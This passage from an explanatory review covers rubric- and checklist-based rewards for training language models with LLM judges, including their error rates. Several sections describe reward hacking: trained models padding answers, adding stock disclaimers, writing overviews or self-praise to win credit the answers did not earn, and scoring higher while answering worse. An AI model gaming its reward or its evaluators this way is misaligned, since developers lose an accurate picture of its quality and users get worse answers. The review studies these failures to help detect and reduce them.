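Here α is the share of the judge's verdict that depends on timing. If a rubric has K equally important criteria, α is 1/K, and one overall comparison gives only about 1/K² as much information about timing as a comparison on timing alone. With five criteria, the shop would need about 25 overall comparisons to learn as much about timing as it would from one comparison on timing alone. This argument is informal and assumes that the judge is equally noisy in both tasks.

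*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues that a judge's independent random errors partly cancel when its scores on several criteria are averaged. With nine equally weighted criteria, the error in the average is a third of the error on one criterion. A bias that affects every criterion, such as a tendency to reward self-praise, doesn't cancel this way.

### A list against a score from 1 to 10

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in training. The researchers collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, and had OpenAI models write criteria for each question from a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common mistake). The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per question and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

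They compared five kinds of reward:

- a score from 1 to 10 with no guidance
- a score from 1 to 10 with the reference answer to compare against
- separate yes/no verdicts on the question's own criteria, added up with fixed weights
- a score from 1 to 10 from a judge that had the question's own criteria
- separate verdicts on four generic criteria, such as accuracy and concision, used for every question

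A single score with the question's own criteria worked best overall. It beat the unguided score by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a 7% gain would take a model from 35% correct to about 37.5%. Gunjal and colleagues think adding up verdicts did less well because fixed weights can be brittle. The generic criteria did worse still, since they missed what each question required.

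The list outperformed the reference answer by a much smaller margin. A further experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing, helps separate the two.

| What the judge had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| Reference answer | 31.7 |
| AI-written criteria, no reference answer used | 32.0 |
| AI-written criteria, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
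| Human-written criteria | 34.8 |

Every model in the table learned from a single score from 1 to 10. The reference answer added about 8 points, as did criteria written without it. Criteria based on the reference answer added 12. Much of the benefit of a list of criteria therefore seems to come from information about what a good answer contains, which a judge can also get from an example.

Weak judges may need that information most, but the evidence is uneven. Gunjal and colleagues found that criteria raised the trained model's score from 22.0 to 26.7 with a 7B Qwen judge, but only from 24.9 to 25.0 with a 14B one. Shan and Shao found that a model learning to write rubrics had to make its criteria more precise when the judge had only 1.7B parameters. This led to stronger trained models than using judges of up to 32B, which accepted vague criteria. They conclude that finer criteria help only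 if the judge can apply them reliably.

### Adding up verdicts or judging the list as a whole

Unlike a program that adds up separate verdicts, a judge that gives one overall score can mark down a reply that meets six criteria but buries the important one.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this on its medical model, keeping the criteria and training algorithm the same. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40% of what the model had lost on the physicians' criteria, a little more than grouping the criteria did. The model still did much worse than before training.

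A single score also has drawbacks. In their prompt, Gunjal and colleagues tell the judge to give a lower score to an answer that violates several criteria, but they don't define any score between 1 and 10. The judge decides how much each criterion counts, and the developer can't see which criteria lowered an answer's score.

### Importance labels and pitfalls

Gunjal and colleagues also retrained the model with parts of the rubrics removed. It scored 37.2 on HealthBench with the full rubrics, 38.8 without the importance labels, 37.2 without the pitfalls, and 34.9 with only the essential criteria. The extra criteria therefore seem to help, while the labels and pitfalls don't. But what appears to be the same full-rubric set-up scored 35.9 in the earlier table, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

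The wording of the pitfalls may explain why they made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues say that pitfalls describe good behaviour, such as avoiding misinformation, so an answer gains credit by meeting one. Yet they give the rubric-writing model only two openings for a pitfall, "Does not mention" and "Recommends", and both naturally lead to descriptions of bad answers.

One of their medical rubrics covers how much bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is too acidic. The safe answer is a partial dose. If an answer recommends the full dose, a pitfall criterion applies, which reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". Taken literally, an answer meets this criterion by recommending the full dose without a warning. When a program adds up the verdicts, a met pitfall is worth 0.9, compared with 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.7 for an important one. In this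 rubric, 0.9 would be 17% of the available credit.

A judge might work out what the writer meant, and the paper doesn't report how often judges took such criteria literally. Gunjal and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a model writing pitfalls has trouble predicting the mistakes the trained model will make.

### Checklists written from failed answers

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) approaches that problem by starting from real answers. Four Qwen models of different sizes answered each instruction, and a much larger one, Qwen2.5-72B, listed the ways an answer could fail. It then turned these into yes/no questions, each with an importance weight from 0 to 100. The researchers did this for 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots.

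The same large model then acted as the judge. Although the items were yes/no questions, it scored each one 25 times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged those scores to reduce noise. Where a program could check an item, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score. The reward was the weighted average of all the item scores.

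Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two answers to each instruction, and the researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. They then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. Unlike in the reinforcement fine-tuning described so far, the model didn't keep producing new answers for the judge to score, so it had fewer chances to learn the judge's weaknesses.

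In early experiments, the model still sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. An overview can touch on every item in a checklist without doing what the user asked, like the outlines that earned full marks in the science experiment described earlier.

The researchers responded by adding the same criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. To meet it, a response must directly address the request "without excessive or off-topic information" and have a style that suits the context. The judge therefore gives a single verdict on two requirements. Because the criterion is only one part of a weighted average, failing it lowers an overview's score but doesn't by itself reduce it to zero. The paper gives no count of overviews before and after the change, so the criterion's effect is unknown.

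The final checklists improved the model on all five benchmarks. The table compares them with two other ways of using the same 72B judge: giving one overall score from 0 to 100, and giving scores from 1 to 5 on four fixed qualities (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty).

| Benchmark | Before training | One overall score | Four fixed qualities | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
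| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.6 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 52.8 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 33.7 | 36.2 |

(The 72.6 may be a misprint, because the five FollowBench results behind it average 70.1.)

The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two test general chat. Training on one overall score made the model slightly worse on all five. The paper's title overstates the results for general chat. Training with Skywork, a model trained specifically to score answers, raised the AlpacaEval result to 44.8, compared with 36.2 for the checklist, but made the model worse at IFEval and FollowBench.

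In one example, a user asked for "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish. When the judge gave a single overall score, it gave 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled mix of languages. With the checklist, it gave the garbled text 0, but the program that accompanied the checklist passed both responses.

The quality of the checklists mattered too. When the large model wrote them from the instruction alone, the trained model scored 76.9 on IFEval, slightly below its score before training, and 72.8 on FollowBench. In a manual check of 50 instructions, 90% of the checklists written from answers had only one requirement per item, compared with 68% of those written from the instruction alone.

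### Broad and narrow criteria

A list can be too general to help. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared four levels of detail on HealthBench: no rubric, five broad qualities such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria that many questions share, and criteria that physicians wrote for each question. Several Qwen judges scored a good and a bad answer to each question, and Dhole counted how often the good one scored higher.

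Judges were most accurate with the question-specific criteria, and they were also more accurate with the 37 shared criteria than with no rubric. They often marked broader criteria as met for both answers, which produced ties. These ties would weaken the training signal, and they also hide a false positive if the bad answer didn't deserve the credit.

The test probably overstates how well the narrow criteria work. Physicians wrote the good answers, while Dhole made the bad ones by telling a model to satisfy the rubrics of other, randomly chosen questions. Such answers will tend to miss what the actual question requires. A model in training produces answers that are much more similar to each other, and Dhole didn't train a model on the different levels.

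What the judge breaks into parts also matters. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had judges decide whether answers were fully supported by a reference. On ASQA, a set of questions that each have several valid interpretations, the incomplete answers covered only half of the reference. The table shows how often the judges chose the right label.

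| Judge | Whole answer | Each claim in the answer | Each claim in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8% | 55.0% | 86.8% |

A judge that checks each claim in an answer can find them all true and still miss what the answer leaves out. Checking whether the answer includes each claim in the reference catches these omissions. On questions about common misconceptions, the bad answers were false rather than incomplete, and checking each of the answer's claims worked at least as well as judging the answer as a whole.

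A rubric that lists what a good answer contains resembles the version in the last column, where Zhang's judges had no instruction to look for anything outside the reference. Such a rubric is good at catching omissions, but a model could add padding or mistakes without losing credit.

### The claim that detail hurts on coding

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, states that detailed rubrics help on reasoning tasks but hurt on coding when they include irrelevant criteria. It cites *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (Li, Mohamud and colleagues, 2025), but that paper is about a narrower question.

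Li, Mohamud and colleagues took GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on pairs of answers and had four models, including GPT-4o-mini itself, grade those verdicts on seven criteria, such as logical soundness and fairness. They kept the verdicts that scored above 4.5 out of 5. The table shows the percentage of kept verdicts that were correct when the graders used short descriptions of the criteria and when they used long ones.

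| Grading model | Reasoning, short | Reasoning, long | Coding, short | Coding, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.97 | 58.33 | 58.06 | 52.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.50 | 65.91 | 60.00 | 60.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.49 | 66.67 | 70.50 | 58.62 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55.56 | 54.22 | 61.11 | 60.53 |

Longer descriptions helped two models by about 3 points on reasoning and hurt two models on coding, which had only 42 questions. GPT-4o's drop on coding corresponds to 18 correct verdicts out of 31 with the short descriptions and 12 out of 23 with the long ones. Claude's drop is larger, but no fraction of 42 or fewer verdicts comes to 70.50%, so that figure is probably wrong.

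The researchers suggest that criteria such as fairness matter little for code. But the short and long versions appear to contain the same seven criteria, so irrelevant criteria can't explain a difference between the versions.

*Rubric Is All You Need* (2025) tested the grading of code itself and found the opposite, that judges with a rubric graded programs more like human markers than judges without one did. Their marks were also closer to human marks when they received the whole rubric at once instead of one point at a time, which fits the single-score results in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Neither experiment on code used the grades to train a model.

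### What finer criteria cost

Judging each criterion separately takes more computing. With 16 answers to a question and an average of 7.5 criteria, a judge has to make 120 decisions instead of 16. In the checklist experiment, grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight high-end GPUs. Averaging 5 scores per item instead of 25 cut this to 40 hours, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

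Badly written criteria can be worse than none. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites an experiment in which carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing the better of two answers from 55.6% to 42.9%. When Dhole had a 14B model write HealthBench rubrics without examples, 56% of the physicians' criteria had no close match in the model's lists. Showing the model rubrics for similar questions reduced this to 41%, but its lists then contained more repetition, so an answer could earn credit twice for the same point.

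Some kinds of quality may not divide into criteria. Chen and colleagues describe a test on legal work in which rubric scores correlated with the true quality ranking at only 0.150, while comparing answers in pairs reached 0.908.

### Benchmark gains and undeserved credit

None of these training gains shows that a list reduced false positives. In the main comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and scored HealthBench, so a trick that fooled it in training could also have raised the test score. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more reliable evidence of real improvement because multiple-choice questions have fixed answers, but it doesn't measure how accurately the judge applied individual criteria.

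HealthBench may also favour answers that include more. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), about three-quarters of the benchmark's criteria require something to be present, and fewer than a quarter require something to be absent.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that as the model's checklist score rose during training, a judge from the same family as the training judge became more generous relative to an outside judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of the physicians' criteria on which it passed answers that DeepSeek failed rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half afterwards. DeepSeek may be stricter, but that would not explain why the gap grew.

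Two judges that saw no rubric also compared the medical answers from before and after training. DeepSeek preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 94%. On writing tasks, which used the same method of adding up verdicts, both judges almost always preferred the trained model. Adding up verdicts therefore doesn't always make answers worse, but you can't tell from a higher checklist score whether the answers got better or worse.

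## Yes/no criteria that judges credit wrongly

A checklist score can rise even when the answers don't improve, because judges sometimes mark a criterion as met when it isn't. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the data company Scale AI, tracked these mistakes during training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own list of weighted yes/no criteria. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, and kept everything else the same.

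Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers from each stage of training but never supplied rewards. They had the same rubrics and grading prompt as the training judge, so any difference in scores came from the judges themselves.

### Error rates before training

The researchers first compared the verdicts of possible training judges with the reference judges' majority verdict on the untrained model's answers to 1,000 prompts in each subject.

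| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly refused | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

These figures are shares of all verdicts, although the paper calls them false-positive and false-negative rates. The share of unmet criteria that a judge credits must therefore be higher than its reported false-positive rate. On medical prompts, the reference judges gave the untrained model about 29% of the available credit. If that means it met roughly 29% of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini credited about 15% of the unmet ones, and nearly a third of the credits it gave were undeserved. By the same estimate, gpt-oss-120b credited about 7% of the unmet criteria, and about 16% of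 its credits were undeserved. Qwen3-30B-A3B almost never refused deserved credit, but it credited about half of the unmet criteria.

### The exploitation rate

To follow the errors through training, the researchers tested the model every 25 steps on 300 prompts per subject. They looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge had refused at the previous test and now accepted. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credits that all three reference judges reject:

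exploitation rate = weight of new credits that every reference judge rejects / weight of all new credits

Suppose the kettle shop scores each criterion yes or no and compares two tests of its model, using the kettle complaint and a complaint about a late parcel.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, before → now | Reference judges that reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle: timing | 0.3 | no → yes | 3 of 3 |
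| Kettle: tone | 0.2 | no → yes | 2 of 3 |
| Parcel: remedy | 0.5 | no → yes | 0 of 3 |
| Parcel: timing | 0.3 | yes → yes | 3 of 3 |

The new credits have a total weight of 1.0. The kettle's timing, with a weight of 0.3, is the only one that all the reference judges reject, so the exploitation rate is 30%. The parcel's timing is also wrong, but the judge had already credited it at the earlier test. The kettle's tone doesn't count because one reference judge accepted it. Requiring all the reference judges to reject a credit makes the measure conservative.

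With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so the judge's errors came to dominate what the model was learning. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The medicine figures are close to the estimated 16% rate of undeserved credits before training, so training did little to make the strong judge's errors more common.

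The share of new credits that are wrong can rise because the judge makes more mistakes or because the model makes fewer real gains. If 39 of 100 new credits are wrong and the number of correct ones later falls from 61 to 21, the rate rises to 65% with no extra mistakes. Real gains did stop here, as the reference judges' medical score for the weak-judge model levelled off at about 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. The researchers found that the number of wrong credits also grew.

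The pattern was similar on HealthBench, which wasn't part of the training. The score of the medical model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge peaked at 0.319 and finished at 0.316. Larger trained models, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, scored higher with the reference judges, but their exploitation rates still started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points.

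The reference judges can also be wrong. The researchers compared all the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, using a score that weighs passes and fails equally, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. The reference judges scored 79 to 81, gpt-oss-120b scored about 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Since gpt-oss-120b, the strong training judge, agreed with experts about as well as the reference judges did, some of the credits counted as wrong may be judgment calls rather than errors.

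*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks a similar measure, the share of all criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects. It points out that a fixed bias in either judge shifts a score curve by a constant amount, so the evidence of hacking is a gap that widens during training. By that standard, the rise under GPT-4o-mini is much more telling than the steady 15% to 28% under gpt-oss-120b. (A strong judge can still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important, which the next section covers.)

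Reference judges are expensive to run throughout training, so Scale AI's researchers also tried a check that needs no judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write ten answers to each prompt, and measured how much the probability of those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This gap should shrink as the model learns to meet criteria it can't see. In the weak-judge runs, the gap stopped shrinking partway through, within 100 steps of the point where the reference judges' scores peaked. The training judge's own scores, however, kept rising until the end or close to it.

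### What the judges got wrong

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 wrong credits. For each, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations, then wrote a sentence explaining why the training judge was wrong. A smaller model sorted the sentences into types. The table gives the share of each type, with made-up examples from the shop.

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | Reply that wrongly gets credit |
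|---|---|---|---|
| One part missing | 32.9% | Grants the refund and says when the money will arrive | "We've refunded you in full." |
| Too few items | 3.1% | Gives three ways to return the kettle | Gives two |
| Implied content counted as stated | 17.9% | Says that return postage is free | "Use the label in the box." |
| Reason or qualification missing | 16.6% | Explains why a cracked kettle is unsafe | "Please don't use the kettle." |
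| Related idea accepted | 8.3% | Offers a refund | Offers a voucher |
| Topic matched, but not the claim | 21.1% | Says that the refund takes five working days | "Refund times depend on your bank." |

These types overlap. If a criterion requires a recommendation and a reason, an answer that omits the reason could count as missing a part or missing a reason. Those two rows and the one for too few items add up to 52.6%, so in over half the cases the judge gave full credit for an incomplete answer.

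The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and barely changed between subjects or during training. The researchers conclude that these mistakes reflect a general difficulty in checking rubrics, not the weaknesses of one model. The criteria could also explain the similar mix, because both judges graded the same rubrics. The researchers don't report what share of the criteria had several parts, so it's unclear whether judges are more likely to get such criteria wrong or such criteria are just common.

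The grading prompt already told judges to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. All the runs used this rule, so nobody knows how many mistakes it prevented, but the judges' most common error was still passing answers that missed a part. Repeating the rule in the rubric therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem. Grading each criterion in a separate call didn't help much either, changing the judges' agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 percentage points.

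Under the prompt's one exception, an answer doesn't need to cover everything in a list that a criterion introduces with "such as", "for example" or "including". A shop that writes "explains the refund, including when the money will arrive" may therefore accidentally make the date optional.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested more directly whether judges look for the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever met the criterion, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of them, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. When Fan and Yoon deleted general statements instead, the judges still credited 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content lowered the share credited by only 11 percentage points more than deleting general statements. Some of the answers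 may never have met the criterion, but then the original credit was already a mistake.

### Rewriting the criteria

Rewriting a criterion to name what the judge must find in the answer can make each kind of mistake less likely. The first criterion below paraphrases one from the Scale AI rubrics, the second is Fan and Yoon's example, and the third is the shop's.

| Mistake | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
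| Part missing | Says that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood | (1) Says that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. (2) Says that this dilutes the blood. |
| Implied content | Considers the patient's location | Asks for the patient's location |
| Topic only | Says that the refund takes five working days | Says that the refund takes five working days. Not met if the reply gives another figure or only says that times vary. |

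In Fan and Yoon's example, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this depends on the region. The model replied that guidelines differ between regions, without giving a schedule or asking where the patient lived, and the judge marked the location criterion as met. The original wording, "considers", arguably allows that verdict, but the new wording, "asks for", doesn't. However, the new wording would also fail a reply that gave the correct schedule for each region, which would be more useful than a question.

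*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) recommends putting the correct answer in factual criteria so that the judge can check the answer without relying on memory. For example, one criterion in the Scale AI rubrics requires at least three symptoms of a condition. If it listed the accepted symptoms, the judge would only have to match the answer against the list, but an incomplete list would lead the judge to reject a correct answer.

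Clearer wording can also keep a judge from wrongly denying credit. Mehta and colleagues had a criterion that a poem should avoid alliteration, and the judge failed one poem for the words "his heart". After they specified that alliteration meant the repetition of stressed opening consonants, the judge gave the right verdicts. They also edit answers to see whether the judge's verdict changes when it should. A later section describes this kind of test.

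### When to split "A and B"

Splitting a criterion stops the judge from giving full credit to a reply that meets only half of it, but the reply is then guaranteed partial credit. Suppose the shop has one criterion worth 0.8, "grants the refund and says when the money will arrive". A reply that grants the refund without a date should get nothing, but the judge sometimes passes it. The shop could split this into one criterion for the refund, worth 0.5, and another for the date, worth 0.3. The table shows the average credit for that reply, assuming the judge grades the separate parts correctly.

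| How often the judge passes the half answer | One criterion | Two criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.50 |

A complete reply gets 0.8 whether or not the criterion is split. Splitting lowers the half answer's average credit only if the judge would otherwise pass it more than 62.5% of the time (0.5 / 0.8). If the judge is accurate, splitting raises that credit.

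Giving credit for half an answer may be fine, because a customer is better off with a refund and no date than with neither. In other cases, half an answer is useless or harmful. "Tells the customer to unplug the cracked kettle and then how to empty it" should earn credit only as a whole, because instructions for emptying the kettle are dangerous if they don't say to unplug it first. The shop could have the judge check the two parts separately and have a program give credit only if both pass. The judge would then have to look for each part, but half an answer would earn nothing.

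Mehta and colleagues warn that limiting each criterion to literally one thing weakens the signal. They recommend the smallest unit that still means something. For example, "five" and "working days" shouldn't be separate criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, described earlier, comes closest to testing the effect of splitting compound criteria during training. Each of its groups of medical criteria was in effect a compound criterion, the kind that Scale AI's judges often got wrong. Yet the model did better when trained with these groups than when each criterion earned separate credit.

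The incentives help explain this, because under a joint condition, improving on one criterion raises the score only when the answer also meets the rest of the group. If a model meets each of the other two criteria in a group half the time, independently, learning to meet the third earns the group's credit only a quarter of the time. The model therefore gains little by learning only the easy criteria in many groups.

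Credit for each group didn't need to be all-or-nothing. A version with four levels of credit scored 36.3 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 36.8 for the all-or-nothing version. Grouping criteria without rewriting them helped less in science. It recovered at most 3.2 points there, compared with 7.5 for groups that a model had rewritten as single descriptions. The paper suggests that long groups of technical requirements overload the judge.

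Strict conditions can also make results worse. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on rubrics in which some criteria are prerequisites for others. They compared a plain weighted sum with a hard gate, which cancels a criterion's credit if its prerequisite fails, and a discount, which only reduces that credit. On a set of HealthBench questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.7 with the sum, 54.6 with the gate and 62.9 with the discount. The three methods ranked in the same order on a writing benchmark and a legal one, and also with a Llama model.

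The discount depends on how sure the judge is that the answer meets the prerequisite:

adjusted credit = credit × (p + (1 − p) × r)

Here p is the probability that the answer meets the prerequisite, and r is the share of credit that remains if it doesn't, which was 0.2 for a strong prerequisite. Suppose the refund is a strong prerequisite for the date, which is worth 0.3. A reply that gives a date but clearly refuses the refund earns 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for the date. If the judge is only 50% sure about the refund, the date earns 0.18. With a hard gate, a single wrong verdict on the refund would also remove all credit for the date.

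A joint condition therefore makes most sense when half an answer has no value and the judge is reliable on both parts. If the judge is unreliable, its errors do less damage with a discount.

### Asking the judge for a quotation

If a judge has to quote the sentence that meets a criterion, it should be less likely to credit something the answer never states. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, January 2026) introduces RULERS, a method that includes this requirement.

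RULERS has a model turn a written rubric into a checklist, which the judge uses unchanged for every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and quotes evidence with the number of the sentence it came from. A program checks that the quoted words appear in that sentence. Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the results to the human scale.

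The table shows how closely GPT-4o-mini's scores as judge agreed with human scores, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Task | One overall score | Overall score, adjusted to human scale | RULERS without quotations | Full RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.374 | 0.398 |
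| Language learners' essays | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.509 | 0.529 |
| Text written from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

The full RULERS method did best on all four tasks, but the quotations added only 0.02 to 0.05, which on most tasks is within the statistical uncertainty. On essays, most of the improvement came from other parts of the method. RULERS's advantage also depends on the judge. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.206 on summaries, while a simpler checklist method scored 0.259.

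The program checks only that a quotation is genuine, so a judge could credit "says that the refund takes five working days" even if the sentence it quotes is "Refund times depend on your bank." Quotations should therefore help more when the content is missing than when the reply discusses the right topic without making the claim. They also work poorly for judging qualities such as tone. For those, RULERS accepts a general comment with supporting passages, or lowers its confidence and may flag the text for human review. Human review of every answer in a training run would be impractical.

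Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they regraded the self-praising science answers described earlier. The judge's new instructions cut the average score by about half, to 0.422, and checking the quotations afterwards lowered it only slightly more, to 0.404.

Neither team trained a model against a judge that had to quote the response it was scoring. A model trained that way could learn to write sentences that are easy to quote. Hong and colleagues warn that a transparent, standardised scoring method may be easier to game once people learn its patterns.

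### Rewording criteria during training

Scale AI's researchers identified the mistakes but didn't train a model on rewritten criteria. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on carefully worded rubrics, and the share of criteria it met on unseen tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. They didn't run a comparison with ordinary wording, so the result doesn't show that following their wording advice caused the gain.

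Fan and Yoon changed both the scoring and the wording of criteria during training. Their judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so a reply that omits the required content should get nothing, even if it seems to fit the topic well. After each stage of training, a model proposes a clearer wording for a criterion. The new wording replaces the old one only if it brings verdicts closer to those of a reference panel on 20 held-out cases and a separate check finds that the meaning hasn't changed. The method also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model being trained often fails.

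Qwen3-4B scored 8.83 before training on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench. Standard GRPO with a fixed rubric raised this to 10.56, and the full method raised it to 13.02. Dropping the checks for content and support lowered the full method's score by 1.22 points, and keeping the original wording and weights lowered it by 3.17. The method also raised accuracy from 72.4% to 78.4% on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with fixed answers, so the gains don't come only from pleasing a judge.

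The wording alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. When Fan and Yoon trained a new model with the final rubric from the start, it scored only 9.04, lower than ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. They suggest that revising the rubric helped because the revisions followed the model's mistakes as it learned. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance. In their HealthBench set-up, GPT-5.4-mini was the training judge, the author of the new wordings and the reference panel that approved them, so a blind spot in that model could have gone undetected in every check.

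## Checklists that reward inclusion and overlook errors

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward the worse answer. Suppose a shop's rubric gives points for the right refund, a date and a polite tone. A reply that has all three but also promises a free toaster that the shop doesn't offer gets full marks, because the rubric has no penalty for false promises.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the Scale AI paper on judge errors, also tests for this problem. For 500 medical prompts, the three reference judges compared the untrained model's answers with those of the model trained with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

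Both comparisons produced a winner on 432 of the prompts. The trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of these, and the reverse happened on only eight.

### What got better and what got worse

The judges without the rubric also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
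| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These judges' own instructions probably influenced the result. The prompt told them to count false claims and to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. The correctness scale also depends on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two false claims and a 1 for five or more. A long answer can therefore score lower than a short one even if the same share of its claims is true. That may be the right standard for medical advice, where each false claim can do harm, but a judge with different instructions might have scored the longer answers higher.

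The trained model also lost to the untrained one in the other three runs. Overall quality dropped more with the weak judge than with the strong one, by 2.26 points versus 0.95 in medicine and 1.65 versus 0.31 in science. Even the science model trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of its comparisons.

### Where the extra points came from

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) sorts criteria by their wording into two kinds, which can be called inclusion criteria and fault criteria. Inclusion criteria require an answer to contain something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, while fault criteria require it to avoid something, such as an invented claim. "Correctly states the dose" is an inclusion criterion despite the word "correctly", because an answer can meet it by including one fact, whatever else it gets wrong.

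The Scale AI researchers had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for their 500 prompts in a similar way. Inclusion criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and fault criteria 8.6%. The last two rows of the table are the fault criteria.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
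| Uses a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids something forbidden | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The total score rose by 13.5 points, from 29.2% to 42.7%, and almost all of the gain came from inclusion criteria. Disclaimers added about 2.9 points (0.084 × 34.8), more than a fifth of the gain, and a stock sentence about seeing a doctor can earn many of those points. The trained model also did more of what the rubrics forbade, such as inventing eligibility rules, but this lowered its score by only about 0.3 points.

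Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, so that differences in prompt difficulty wouldn't skew the correlations. Answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.525) and to contain more false claims (0.204). The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of inclusion criteria met (−0.008). This suggests that the model made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

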